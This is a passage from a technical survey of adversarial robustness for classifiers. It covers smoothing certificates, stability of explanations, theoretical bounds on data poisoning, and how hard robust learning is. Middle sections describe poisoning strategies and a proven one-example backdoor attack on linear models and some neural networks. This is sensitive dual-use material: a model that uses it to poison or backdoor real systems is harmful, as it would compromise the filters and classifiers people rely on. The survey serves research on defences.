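The model predicts the right direction, but the effect it predicts is too large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so for a random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most about one in ten million. 2,000 attempts per image should then succeed on at most about one image in 5,000, but they succeeded on 41%. Either the boundaries are far from flat, or they are closer to the images than the attack found. The second is quite possible, because the attack tried only one direction for each image.

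Training with random noise did not protect the networks against adversarial attacks. Sutton and colleagues retrained nine of the CIFAR-10 networks with random perturbations added to the training images. With the strongest noise drawn from a ball, median test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 84.6%, while the median share of correctly classified images that were successfully attacked rose from 90.0% to 97.7%.

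### Averaging over noisy copies

Sutton and colleagues also argue that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples, because so few random perturbations change the classifier's answer. This is a good objection to using noise to search for weak points in an existing classifier, but a defender can also use noise to build a different classifier, which takes far fewer samples.

The new classifier makes many noisy copies of the input, runs $f$ on each one and returns the more common answer, which is the sign of the score $T_\rho f(x)$. About 4,200 copies are enough to estimate the score to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, however many features there are.

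Averaging limits how much any one feature can change the score. Let $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and apply the same noise to both. With probability $1-\rho$ the noise replaces feature $i$ with a fresh coin toss, and the two noisy copies are then identical. With probability $\rho$ it keeps feature $i$, and the outputs differ by at most 2. Therefore

$$|T_\rho f(x)-T_\rho f(x')|\le2\rho .$$

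Changing $k$ features moves the score by at most $2\rho k$, so if the score is at distance $m$ from zero, changing fewer than $m/(2\rho)$ features cannot alter the answer. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds against every attack of that size.

Take the majority of 10,001 features again, with an input that has 5,900 features at +1 and 4,101 at −1. Let $\rho=0.1$, so that each feature flips with probability 45%. The majority of a noisy copy is still +1 with probability 96.5%, which gives a score of 0.93. Changing one feature moves the score by at most $2\rho=0.2$, and $0.93/0.2=4.65$, so changing four or fewer features cannot alter the answer. An adversary would actually have to change 900.

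A small part of this gap comes from the simple argument. A tighter certificate asks which classifier with the same score at $x$ would be the easiest to attack. For an attack on $r$ given features, one can sort the noisy copies into groups according to how many of those $r$ features match $x$. All the copies in a group are equally easy to produce from $x$, relative to $x'$, so finding the worst classifier is a small linear program. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) shows that at most $2r+1$ groups are needed, regardless of how many features there are or how many values each can take. When $r$ is large, the certificate is approximately

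$$r\approx\frac{1-\rho^2}{4\rho^2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1+m}{2}\right)\right]^2 .$$

In the example, this gives about 80 features instead of four. That is still far below 900, because the certificate must also hold for classifiers much more fragile than majority.

### What the averaging costs

With $\rho=0.1$, averaging multiplies the Fourier coefficient of a single feature by $0.1$, of a pair by $0.01$ and of a set of five by $0.00001$. If the classifier relies on combinations of many features, averaging removes almost all of their contribution.

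With $\rho=0.1$, the averaged version of tribes with 710 blocks of ten agrees with the original on only about 55% of inputs, little better than guessing. Individual features dominate what remains after averaging, so the averaged classifier behaves more like a vote. With $\rho=0.98$, it agrees with the original on practically every input, but $m/(2\rho)$ is always below 1, so the simple certificate doesn't cover even one flip.

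Parity fails differently, because averaging preserves its sign but shrinks its score. For a ten-feature parity with $\rho=0.1$, the score's magnitude falls to $10^{-10}$, and distinguishing it from zero would take on the order of $10^{20}$ noisy copies.

On uniformly random inputs, averaging offers little protection to any balanced classifier. If $f$ is exactly balanced, Parseval's identity gives

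$$\mathbb E\big[(T_\rho f)^2\big]=\sum_S\rho^{2|S|}\hat f(S)^2\le\rho^2 ,$$

so the square of $m/(2\rho)$ averages at most 1/4. The simple certificate can therefore cover even one flip on at most a quarter of inputs. The input in the worked case was far from typical, since one side led by 1,799 votes, when the median lead on random inputs is about 67.

Certificates are therefore useful mainly when natural inputs contain much more evidence for their class than random bits would. If many features repeat the same information, noise can destroy most of them and the classifier can still label the input correctly.

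### Certificates on image data

Images do contain such repetition, and several methods produce non-trivial certificates for them. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) computed the tight certificate for handwritten digits from MNIST, with each pixel rounded to black or white. For the same averaged network, its certificates were consistently better than those from a method designed for normally distributed noise.

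Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, removed random pixels instead of replacing them with random values. An altered pixel can then affect the answer only if it is among the pixels that remain. Their median certificate covered changes to up to 8 pixels on MNIST, compared with 4 for the earlier method, and 16 pixels on ImageNet, compared with 1. Eight pixels are about 1% of an MNIST image, but 16 pixels are only about 0.03% of a 224 by 224 ImageNet image.

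In attacks on MNIST, Levine and Feizi's classifier withstood changes of up to 31 pixels in the median case, compared with 22 for the best previous defence, but lost about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. Its certificate covers changes of up to 8 pixels. The gap between 8 and 31 could mean that the certificate is too cautious or that the attacks missed some changes that would have succeeded, and only the certified 8 pixels are safe against untried attacks.

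For sparse data, flipping every feature at the same rate works badly. If an email contains 100 of 10,000 possible words, 1% noise removes about one word and adds about 99. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* therefore uses separate flip probabilities for zeros and non-zeros. The calculation then needs at most $(r+1)^2$ groups, a bound that still doesn't depend on the number of features.

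### Stability of explanations

The same methods apply to explanations of a classifier's answers. A feature attribution scores each feature of an input by how much it matters to the classifier's answer, and the highest-scoring features often serve as the explanation. One can check this explanation by hiding all the other features and seeing whether the answer stays the same. If revealing a few more features then changes the answer, the explanation is unreliable.

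*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows how to guarantee stability by averaging the classifier over copies of the input with features hidden at random. If each feature stays visible with probability $\lambda$, revealing one more feature can change a score between 0 and 1 by at most $\lambda$, for the same reason that one flip changes $T_\rho f$ by at most $2\rho$. As with flips, strong guarantees need heavy averaging, which reduces accuracy.

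*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) replaces this worst-case guarantee with a probability. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that revealing a uniformly random set of up to $r$ more features leaves the answer unchanged. In one example, an image network recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the features in the explanation alone, but revealing three more features changes the answer to "coral reef".

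The stability rate is easy to estimate for any classifier, without averaging. Testing $\ln(2/\eta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ random additions is enough to estimate it to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\eta$. For example, about 1,060 tests estimate it to within five percentage points with 99% confidence.

Mild averaging can still help. Jin and colleagues prove that the stability rate is at least $1-B/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the score's distance from the decision boundary and $B$ depends on the classifier. Averaging improves this bound to $1-\lambda B/\gamma$. With $\lambda=1/2$, a guarantee of 80% becomes 90% if $\gamma$ stays the same. But averaging can also move scores closer to the boundary, which would cancel some of the gain.

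The proof needed new techniques because flipping features only shrinks each term of the Fourier expansion, while hiding them also turns part of a term for a large set into terms for its subsets. An expansion into ANDs of visible features avoids this problem, since an AND of $k$ features only shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^k$.

Jin and colleagues also offer a test for what they call hard stability, which requires every addition of up to $r$ features to leave the answer unchanged. If 90 random additions all leave it unchanged, then with 99% confidence at most 5% of additions would change it. This doesn't establish hard stability, because an adversary needs only one addition that changes the answer. If an image has 64 features and the explanation shows 16 of them, there are 18,473 ways to reveal up to three more, and more than 900 of them could still change the answer.

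## How much can an adversary who controls some training examples change the result?

In data poisoning, the adversary changes the classifier's training examples instead of its inputs. The theory of influence applies if we treat the learning algorithm as the function and the training examples as its variables. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the labeled examples, and let $B$ be a yes-or-no property of the trained model, such as letting a particular phishing email through. The function returns 1 if training on $z_1,\dots,z_n$ produces a model with property $B$. Since the examples are random, the model has property $B$ with some probability $\mu$ even if nobody interferes.

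Each variable now has an enormous number of possible values, which can give a single example a large influence. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, gives an input the label of the most similar training example. An adversary who controls one example can submit the phishing email itself with the label "legitimate", and the filter will let that email through unless another example is an exact copy. So every example has influence close to 1. If the filter takes a majority vote among the 101 most similar examples, the adversary may need as many as 51 copies.

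### Data from several parties

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, looked for an attack that works against every learning algorithm, whatever its defences. In their setting, $m$ parties send examples one at a time, and a fixed procedure then turns the examples into a model. The adversary chooses $k$ of the parties before training starts. Whenever one of them sends an example, the adversary can draw it from a different distribution, at a total variation distance of at most $p$ from the honest one. With $p=1$ the adversary fully controls those parties, while with $p=0.1$ each of them still behaves honestly at least 90% of the time.

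For every such protocol, every property $B$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, the theorem states that some attack of this kind raises the probability of $B$ from $\mu$ to at least

$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m}-\varepsilon ,$$

in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the total length of the messages. If the adversary fully controls half the parties, it can raise a 1% chance of failure to 10%, ignoring $\varepsilon$. With a tenth of the parties, the guarantee is only 1.6%.

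The adversary sends only examples that the honest party could have sent. If honest parties always label emails correctly, the adversary does too, and it does damage only by choosing which emails to submit. Checking the labels would therefore not expose it.

For $p=1$, no attack can guarantee more against every protocol. Suppose there are 100 parties, and $B$ occurs only if every party's data pass a test that honest data pass with probability 95.5%. If all the parties are honest, they all pass with probability $0.955^{100}$, or about 1%. An adversary who controls 50 parties can make their data pass, but the other 50 all pass with probability only $0.955^{50}$, or about 10%.

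### Choosing examples by simulation

The formula comes from Ben-Or and Linial's work on coin flipping. For each set of $k$ cheaters among $m$ players, they considered the probability that the output is 1 when that set plays its best strategy for 1. They proved that the geometric mean of these probabilities is at least $\mu^{1-k/m}$. Their proof is a complicated induction that doesn't give an efficient strategy. Iftach Haitner and Eran Omri later found a simple strategy that achieves the same bound for two players, and Mahloujifar and colleagues extended it to any number of players.

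Whenever a party under its control has to send an example, the adversary does the following:

1. It draws a candidate for this example, and values for all later examples, from the honest distributions.
2. It trains a model on the examples already sent together with the simulated ones, and checks whether the model has property $B$.
3. If so, it sends the candidate. If not, it discards everything it has simulated and starts again.

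This procedure favours examples that make $B$ more likely. It multiplies the honest probability of sending each example by $r_i$, which is the probability of $B$ after that example divided by the probability of $B$ before it.

To see why the bound follows, take any training set that leads to $B$. If the adversary controlled every example, the factors $r_1,\dots,r_n$ would multiply to $1/\mu$, because each numerator cancels the next denominator. If it controls only the examples in a set $S$, the attack multiplies the probability of this training set by the factors in $S$ alone. Now let the adversary pick its $k$ parties at random, so that each example is in $S$ with probability $q=k/m$. An average is at least as large as the corresponding geometric mean, and therefore

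$$\mathbb E_S\Big[\prod_{i\in S}r_i\Big]\;\ge\;\prod_{i=1}^n r_i^{\,q}=\mu^{-q}.$$

This holds for every training set that leads to $B$. Those sets had total probability $\mu$ before the attack, so afterward they have total probability at least $\mu^{1-q}$ on average over the choice of parties, and some choice does at least as well as the average. For $p<1$, the adversary uses its control over each example only with probability $p$, so $q=pk/m$. The calculation also shows that an adversary who controls a random set of parties achieves the theorem's bound on average.

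Earlier attacks assumed that the adversary gets to replace each example independently with probability $p$. This model, called $p$-tampering, is similar to Leslie Valiant's 1985 model of learning with malicious noise. But when one party supplies many examples, the adversary controls either all of them or none. The proof doesn't require independence, so Mahloujifar and colleagues call their version generalised $p$-tampering.

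The attack can take a lot of computation. While $B$ has a probability of 1%, the adversary must train about 100 models on average before it can send one example. To guarantee polynomial time, it must stop after some number of attempts. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, proves that $16\ln(2n/\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon\mu)^2$ attempts are enough. For 1,000 examples with $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both at 1%, this is about 20 billion trained models for each example the adversary sends. A real attack would probably need far fewer, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

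The adversary must also be able to draw samples from every party's honest distribution, but it doesn't need the honest parties' actual data. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where definitions of security usually give the adversary any information that might leak. In federated learning, where each party trains on its own data and shares only updates to a common model, the adversary needs to know only how those updates have changed the common model.

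### Amplifying failures that could happen anyway

If $\mu$ is zero, the bound is also zero, whatever share of the parties the adversary controls. The attack can raise the probability only of models that honest data could already produce.

The same limit applies to the model's error rate $R$, which varies with the training set. If honest training gives an average error rate of $\bar R$, the attack raises the average to at least $\mathbb E[R^{1+q}]/\bar R^{\,q}-\varepsilon$. Suppose $\bar R$ is 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Full control of half the parties then guarantees an average of only about 5.08%, before subtracting $\varepsilon$. This particular attack poses little threat to a learner whose error rate is nearly the same on every honest training set.

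The theorem is therefore compatible with algorithms that provably tolerate some poisoned data. Mahloujifar and colleagues point to 2016 work on robust statistics, whose algorithms limit the damage to an amount that depends on the poisoned fraction but not on the number of features. Those algorithms rely on assumptions about the honest data, whereas the universal attack must work without them.

### Choosing whom to corrupt during training

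An adversary can do much more if it doesn't have to choose its parties in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two such adversaries. An adaptive adversary watches the messages arrive and can take over any party that has not yet sent its message. A strongly adaptive adversary sees the message a party is about to send and then decides whether to replace it.

*A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020) gives an example, similar to the blacklist filter described earlier, that separates adaptive from strongly adaptive adversaries. In terms of training data, suppose $B$ occurs only if no example contains a certain rare phrase, and each honest example contains it with probability $1/n$. An adaptive adversary can't tell which examples will contain the phrase, so controlling half of the examples raises the probability of $B$ only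 from about 37% to about 61%. A strongly adaptive adversary replaces the few examples that contain it.

If each party sends one example and all examples arrive in a single round, the strongly adaptive adversary is a per-input adversary whose input is the whole training set, like an insider who can edit a finished data set. The argument that bounded the average distance to a classifier's errors requires only that the variables be independent. So if the examples are independent, the average number of replacements needed to produce $B$ is at most $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\mu)/2}$. With a million examples and $\mu=1\%$, this is about 1,520, and twice that many are enough for 99% of training sets.

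The insider can raise the chance of a failure from 1% to 99% by editing 0.3% of the examples. For an adversary who controls a fixed 0.3% of the parties, the formula of Mahloujifar and colleagues guarantees an increase only from 1% to 1.01%.

Goldwasser and colleagues studied coin-flipping protocols in which each player can send a long message instead of one bit. They proved that no one-round protocol can withstand more than about $\sqrt n$ strongly adaptive corruptions, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof shortens the messages step by step until each is a single bit, and then applies a 1989 theorem of David Lichtenstein, Nathan Linial and Michael Saks. They also proved the same bound for ordinary adaptive adversaries when the order of the messages doesn't affect the outcome. Many learning algorithms meet this condition because they don't use the order of their examples.

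For such algorithms, a short derivation extends the bound to a fixed set of examples. Assume that all examples come from the same distribution, and that the adversary sees the honest examples before it writes its own. The adversary simulates the adaptive strategy by feeding it the honest examples one by one, as if they were just arriving, and recording what it would have submitted. The resulting training set has the same distribution as after a real adaptive attack, apart from the order, which doesn't matter. An adversary who controls any fixed set of about $\sqrt n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, can therefore force one of the two outcomes, $B$ or its absence, with high probability, but may not be able to choose which.

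### Sources that contribute many times

A hospital or a phone taking part in federated learning usually contributes many times during training. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved that an adaptive adversary can change the result by controlling only about $\sqrt n$ of the $n$ parties, again up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of rounds or the length of the messages. This settled a 1985 conjecture by Ben-Or and Linial. Earlier adaptive attacks changed individual examples, and the new result makes it possible to analyse attacks that take over whole sources.

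The attack tracks the probability of the desired outcome as messages arrive. If the next message could change this probability a lot, the adversary is more likely to take over its sender. The adversary then shifts the distribution of the message towards favourable values instead of always sending the best one. Training therefore stays fairly close to how it would run without the attack, which makes the attack much easier to analyse over many rounds.

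The theorem is asymptotic, and the probability that the attack fails shrinks only like $1/\log\log n$, which is still 0.38 for a million parties. The adversary again may not be able to choose the outcome, as the example of the rare phrase shows. This is a serious restriction because, as Haitner and Karidi-Heller note, a poisoning attack usually needs a particular outcome.

If the adversary must choose its parties before training, more rounds can help the defender a great deal. Some coin-flipping protocols with several rounds withstand every fixed coalition of slightly less than half the players. Most of these protocols elect a leader, who then tosses the coin. A fixed coalition can do little if the leader is not a member, but an adaptive adversary can wait for the election and then take over the leader. Therefore, when training has many rounds, a fixed coalition of, say, 40% of the parties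 does not always have near-certain control.

### What the coalition theorem implies for training sets

When all the examples arrive in one round, the 2026 coalition theorem guarantees near-certain control of some outcome. It covers cases that the argument based on interchangeable examples doesn't, such as examples from different kinds of sources or an algorithm that processes them in a particular order. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani state the theorem for functions of independent variables in general, and this report derives the application to training sets.

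Any random example $z_i$ can be generated from a number $u_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. We divide the interval into one piece for each possible example, with length equal to that example's probability, and $z_i$ is the example whose piece contains $u_i$. The distribution can differ from one training example to another. If the learning algorithm is deterministic, whether the trained model has property $B$ is a function of $n$ independent uniform numbers. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani's theorem covers all such functions that arise in practice. So for every $\varepsilon>0$, an adversary who controls the right set of $O(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ examples can force either $B$ or its absence with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

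Choosing $u_i$ means choosing an example that could have appeared in honest data, so the coalition again needs no wrong labels. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the constant doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, the size of the model or the number of features. If training uses random numbers, such as for the initial weights, the argument applies once those numbers are fixed, and the adversary has to know them.

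The outcome a small coalition can force may be harmless. For example, if the phishing email gets through only when the rare phrase is absent from the training set, the coalition can guarantee only that the filter blocks the email.

The coalition must also see all the other examples before it chooses its own. Someone who adds the last batch to a public data set might be able to do this, but most contributors can't. Examples collected from the web are often copies of one another, which violates the assumption of independence.

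Even if all the assumptions hold, the coalition is large. For a million training examples, $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is about 269,000, and Friedgut's later improvement to $n/\log n$ reduces this to about 72,000. Both figures leave out constants so large that neither theorem guarantees anything at realistic sizes.

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors next to $\sqrt n$, and the small loss $\varepsilon$. The adversaries fully control whatever they corrupt.

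| Adversary | What it sees before it acts | Rounds | What it must control | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parties | messages sent so far | any number | $k$ of $m$ parties | raises the chosen $B$ from $\mu$ to $\mu^{1-k/m}$ |
| Fixed examples | all other examples | one | $n/\log n$ examples | forces $B$ or its absence |
| Fixed examples, all interchangeable | all other examples | one | $\sqrt n$ examples | forces $B$ or its absence |
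| Adaptive | messages sent so far | any number | $\sqrt n$ parties | forces $B$ or its absence |
| Strongly adaptive | the whole training set | one | $\sqrt n$ examples | forces the chosen $B$, if $\mu$ is at least a constant |

### One poisoned example in a linear model

These theorems describe the least that an adversary can achieve against any learner, but some common learners are far more vulnerable. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the adversary's chosen answer whenever the adversary adds a particular pattern to an input.

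The adversary picks a random direction in input space and adds one training example, a very long vector in that direction. When there are many features, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost all of the clean examples, so they do little to stop the model from fitting the poisoned one. Fitting it shifts the model's weights along the chosen direction. The adversary can later push an input across the decision boundary by adding a large enough vector in the same direction. Peinemann and colleagues extend the approach to some neural networks.

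For a linear classifier, the adversary needs to know how large the inputs can be, how many training examples there are, and how the training works. It doesn't need to see any honest example. Earlier guarantees for a single poisoned example assumed that the adversary knew either the exact training data or their exact distribution.

By comparison, under the universal formula, an adversary who controls one party in a million raises a 1% chance of failure by only about 0.000005 percentage points. That formula has to hold for every learner, and its adversary may submit only plausible examples and can't change the inputs after training. Peinemann and colleagues' adversary exploits a particular kind of model, submits an example that may look nothing like honest data, and also changes the later inputs.

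A defender might catch such an attack by discarding unusually large examples, because the theorem can require the poisoned example to be much larger than any honest one. In experiments on standard data sets, including one of spam emails, the attack succeeded every time with far smaller examples. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect these smaller examples.

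## Can a robust classifier be learned from examples?

Even if nobody tampers with the training data, a reasonable number of examples may not contain enough information to build a robust classifier. For an AND of some of the features, one of the simplest kinds of rule, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of flips $r$ the classifier must withstand.

A learner receives random inputs $x$ with their true labels $c(x)$, where $c$ is an unknown function from a known class, and outputs a classifier $h$. The robust error of $h$ is its adversarial risk at $r$ flips under the error-region definition, which counts an attack as successful if $h$ is wrong about the altered input.

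Robust learning is efficient if, for every target in the class, a number of examples polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ is enough to achieve a robust error of at most $\varepsilon$ with high confidence. When $r=0$, this is Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning.

Valiant's model makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs, but robust learning has to. Suppose features 1 and 2 always agree in natural inputs, and the true label equals one of them. A learner cannot tell which one from any number of examples. An adversary can flip feature 1 so that the two disagree, and the answer $h$ gives is then wrong for one of the two possible targets, so the robust error is 1/2 or more for at least one target. Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell prove in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that a single flip causes the same failure for every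 nontrivial class, where a trivial class has either one function or two that differ on every input.

The positive results assume that changing one feature of an input changes its probability by at most a constant factor. Fair bits satisfy this condition, and so do some distributions with mildly dependent features.

### Two rules that examples cannot tell apart

Let $c_1$ be the AND of 20 features and $c_2$ the AND of 20 others. A random input satisfies each with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. With 100,000 training examples, there is an 83% chance that none satisfies either AND. Every label is then −1 under both rules, so the examples cannot be used to distinguish $c_1$ from $c_2$.

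An adversary with ten flips can easily make the two rules disagree. If at least ten of the features in $c_1$ are already +1, it can set the rest to +1, which makes $c_1$ true and almost always leaves $c_2$ false. The same attack works with the two rules swapped, and at least one of the two attacks is possible on 83% of inputs. On each of these inputs, $h$ misclassifies the altered input for at least one of the two targets. If the target is equally likely to be either rule, the learner's average robust error is therefore at least $0.83\times0.83/2$, or 34%. Yet a classifier that always answers −1 has an ordinary error of one in a million.

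For general $r$, the proof uses two disjoint ANDs of $2r$ features each. The probability that all $m$ examples are negative for both is $(1-4^{-r})^{2m}$, so each extra flip quadruples the number of examples needed.

| Flips | Features in each AND | Share of inputs satisfying a given AND | Examples at which the learner still has a 50% chance of seeing only −1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 350 |
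| 10 | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 360,000 |
| 15 | 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 370 million |
| 20 | 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 380 billion |

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) states the lower bound for robustly learning ANDs as $2^{\kappa r}$ examples, for any $\kappa<2$ and large enough $r$. The bound also applies to every class that contains the ANDs, including linear classifiers. Once $r$ grows faster than $\log n$, no polynomial number of examples is enough, although ordinary learning of ANDs takes only about $n$ examples.

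This difficulty does not follow from Harper's theorem, which, with 10,000 features and 20 flips, allows a classifier with an ordinary error of about 2% to have a robust error of only 5%. An earlier lower bound by Diochnos and colleagues covers many more classes. But as Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, it has the form $2^{\Omega(r^2/n)}$, which is uninformative until $r$ is about $\sqrt n$.

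### Why about log n flips are manageable

FIND-S, the feature-deleting algorithm that Diochnos and colleagues tested, can withstand order $\log n$ flips when the target is an AND. If the target has few features, positive examples are common enough for the algorithm to find it exactly. If the target has many features, the training sample may contain no positive examples, but the adversary usually can't make the target true with so few flips.

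Suppose there are 1,000 features and an adversary can flip ten of them. If the target has at least 30 features, a random input has ten or fewer of them at −1 with probability at most 4.9%. FIND-S never deletes a feature that belongs to the target, so it can be wrong only where the target is true. The adversary can reach such an input only when ten or fewer of the target's features are at −1, so the robust error is at most 4.9%. If the target has 29 features or fewer, about 12 billion examples are enough to find it exactly with 99% confidence. This sample size is polynomial in $n$, but far larger than most real data sets.

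The same idea extends to decision lists. A $k$-decision list is a sequence of rules that each test at most $k$ features, such as "if the email contains *urgent* and *invoice*, answer spam; otherwise go to the next rule".

When $k=1$, if the target and the learned list disagree on an input that both classify within their first $d$ rules, then at most $2d$ features determine that disagreement. For fair bits, the lists therefore disagree on at least $4^{-d}$ of all inputs. If the learner's ordinary error is below $4^{-d}$, no such input exists, so the adversary can cause an error only by pushing the input past the first $d$ rules of one list, which requires making $d$ conditions fail at once. When $d$ is a large enough multiple of $\log n$, the adversary rarely has enough flips to do this, and $4^{-d}$ is still only polynomially small.

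For larger $k$, Gourdeau and colleagues write the error region as a union of polynomially many sets. Each set consists of the inputs that satisfy a list of clauses, where a clause is an OR of at most $k$ features or negated features. They then consider two cases:

- If many clauses share no features, a random input violates so many of them that about $\log n$ flips can't repair them all.
- If only a few do, take as many clauses as possible that share no features. Every other clause contains one of their features. Fixing those features in every possible way gives polynomially many cases, and in each case the remaining clauses have at most $k-1$ features, so the argument can be repeated.

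An ordinary learning algorithm for decision lists is therefore robust, given enough examples to make its ordinary error polynomially small. But for fair bits, the exponent of $n$ in Gourdeau's bound is of order $k\,8^k4^{k^2}$. With $k=3$ that is about 400 million, ignoring constants, so the theorem is not a practical guide to sample size.

Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether every sample-efficient PAC learner is robust to $\log n$ flips under the uniform distribution. As stated, the question has a simple counterexample, which uses 1,270 features divided into ten blocks of 127. In each block, one in 128 of the possible settings is a codeword of a Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code, and every other setting is one flip from a codeword. The function $c$ is +1 if all ten blocks are codewords. A random input satisfies $c$ with probability below $10^{-21}$, but an adversary can make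 any input satisfy it with at most ten flips.

If the class contains only $c$ and the constant function −1, ordinary learning is trivial because the two functions are almost identical, but no realistic number of examples gives a learner enough information to produce a classifier that withstands ten flips. With $\log n$ blocks, the required number of examples grows faster than any polynomial. This example doesn't settle the question for natural classes such as linear classifiers.

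### Asking about nearby inputs

A learner might do better if it could ask for the true labels of inputs near its training examples. Gourdeau proves that even then, learning ANDs of features and negated features can take exponentially many examples or queries. There are $2^{2r}$ such ANDs on any given $2r$ features, and each input satisfies exactly one of them, so a label of −1 rules out only the AND that the input satisfies. Even with $2^r$ random examples and $2^{r-1}$ queries, a learner can fail with constant probability.

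A stronger kind of query does help. The learner submits its current classifier and one of its examples, and learns whether the classifier is correct on every input within a given number of flips of that example. If not, the learner receives one that the classifier misclassifies.

The learner must be able to query points as far from the natural inputs as the adversary can move them. Suppose every natural input is all −1s, and the target is the AND of either the first $r$ features or the first $r+1$. Both rules give −1 on every point within $r-1$ flips of the natural input, so queries within that distance can't distinguish them. But an adversary with $r$ flips can make the first rule true and not the second.

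If queries cover all $r$ flips, robust learning becomes possible under any distribution. For ANDs of 1,000 features, about 14,000 examples are enough for a robust error of 5% with 99% confidence, for any $r$. The learner starts with the AND of all features and can delete at least one feature after each reported mistake, so it needs at most 1,000 corrections.

The hard part is now answering the queries. With 1,000 features and up to ten flips, there are about $2.7\times10^{23}$ inputs to check around each example. Adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data, is a practical substitute, but its search for attacks can miss errors.

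### When computation is the obstacle

Sometimes the examples contain enough information to learn a robust classifier, but no fast algorithm can learn one from them. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* proves this by modifying a hard learning problem so that it looks easy.

Suppose a class is hard to learn in reasonable time. We replace each bit of every input with $2r+1$ copies and add the true label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the extra bit and never make a mistake. An adversary can flip that bit, so a robust learner has to work out the label from the rest of the input. The copies still determine the label after $r$ flips, because a majority vote within each block of copies recovers the original bit.

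A fast robust learner would also solve the original problem. We could encode the labelled examples and train the robust learner on them. To classify a new input, we would encode it with an arbitrary extra bit. This encoding would differ from the correct one in at most one bit, so the robust learner would usually give the right answer.

The proof assumes only that some class is hard to learn on average, an assumption no stronger than those behind standard cryptography. But the encoded inputs contain many repeated features, so the result doesn't show that robust learning is computationally hard when the features are independent.

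### Learning from influences

Majority votes are much easier to learn robustly than ANDs because their features have much larger influences. Suppose the target is the majority vote of an unknown, odd-sized subset of $n$ features. Majority is monotone, so each feature's influence equals its correlation with the output. Gourdeau uses the fact that this correlation is at least $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ for each feature in the vote and 0 for every other feature.

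The learner estimates all $n$ correlations and keeps the features whose estimates exceed half that value. With 1,001 features, it must distinguish correlations of 0.025 from correlations of 0, and about 154,000 examples are enough to identify the whole subset with 99% confidence. Its classifier then equals the target, so no number of flips can cause an error.

Each feature in an AND of 20 has influence $2^{-19}$, or about 0.000002, which is far too small to detect with 154,000 examples. Kahn, Kalai and Linial's theorem shows that the features of a balanced function can't all have such small influence, but a long AND is far from balanced.

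Large influences can help a learner even if they make the target fragile. Flipping any relevant feature of a parity function changes its output, but two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity with ordinary error below 1/2 must have found the target. Gourdeau shows that parities are therefore robustly learnable against any number of flips.

### Low-degree learning

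The correlation method extends to larger sets of features. In 1993, Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan showed how to learn any function whose Fourier weight is mostly on small sets. The learner estimates $\hat f(S)$ for every set of at most $d$ features by averaging $f(x)x_S$ over the examples, and outputs the sign of the resulting polynomial $g$. The error satisfies

$$\Pr[f(x)\ne\operatorname{sgn}g(x)]\le\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]=\sum_S\big(\hat f(S)-\hat g(S)\big)^2 .$$

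The right-hand side consists of the weight on sets with more than $d$ elements and the estimation errors. The method estimates at most about $n^d$ coefficients, so it takes polynomial time for fixed $d$.

A function with low noise sensitivity has little weight on large sets of features. Noise at rate $\delta$ removes at least 86% of the contribution of any set with $1/\delta$ or more features, so the total weight on such sets is at most about $2.3\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta[f]$.

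Diakonikolas and colleagues applied this to polynomial threshold functions, which output the sign of a polynomial. They proved that a polynomial threshold function of degree $d$ has average sensitivity at most $2n^{1-1/2^d}$. They also proved a bound of order $2^{O(d)}n^{1-1/(4d+2)}\log n$, which has a better exponent when $d$ is larger than 4. In 1994, Craig Gotsman and Linial had conjectured that the maximum average sensitivity is of order $d\sqrt n$. Daniel Kane later proved that the conjectured exponent of $n$, 1/2, is correct for fixed $d$, up to logarithmic factors, and Brynmor Chapman disproved the conjecture in its exact form.

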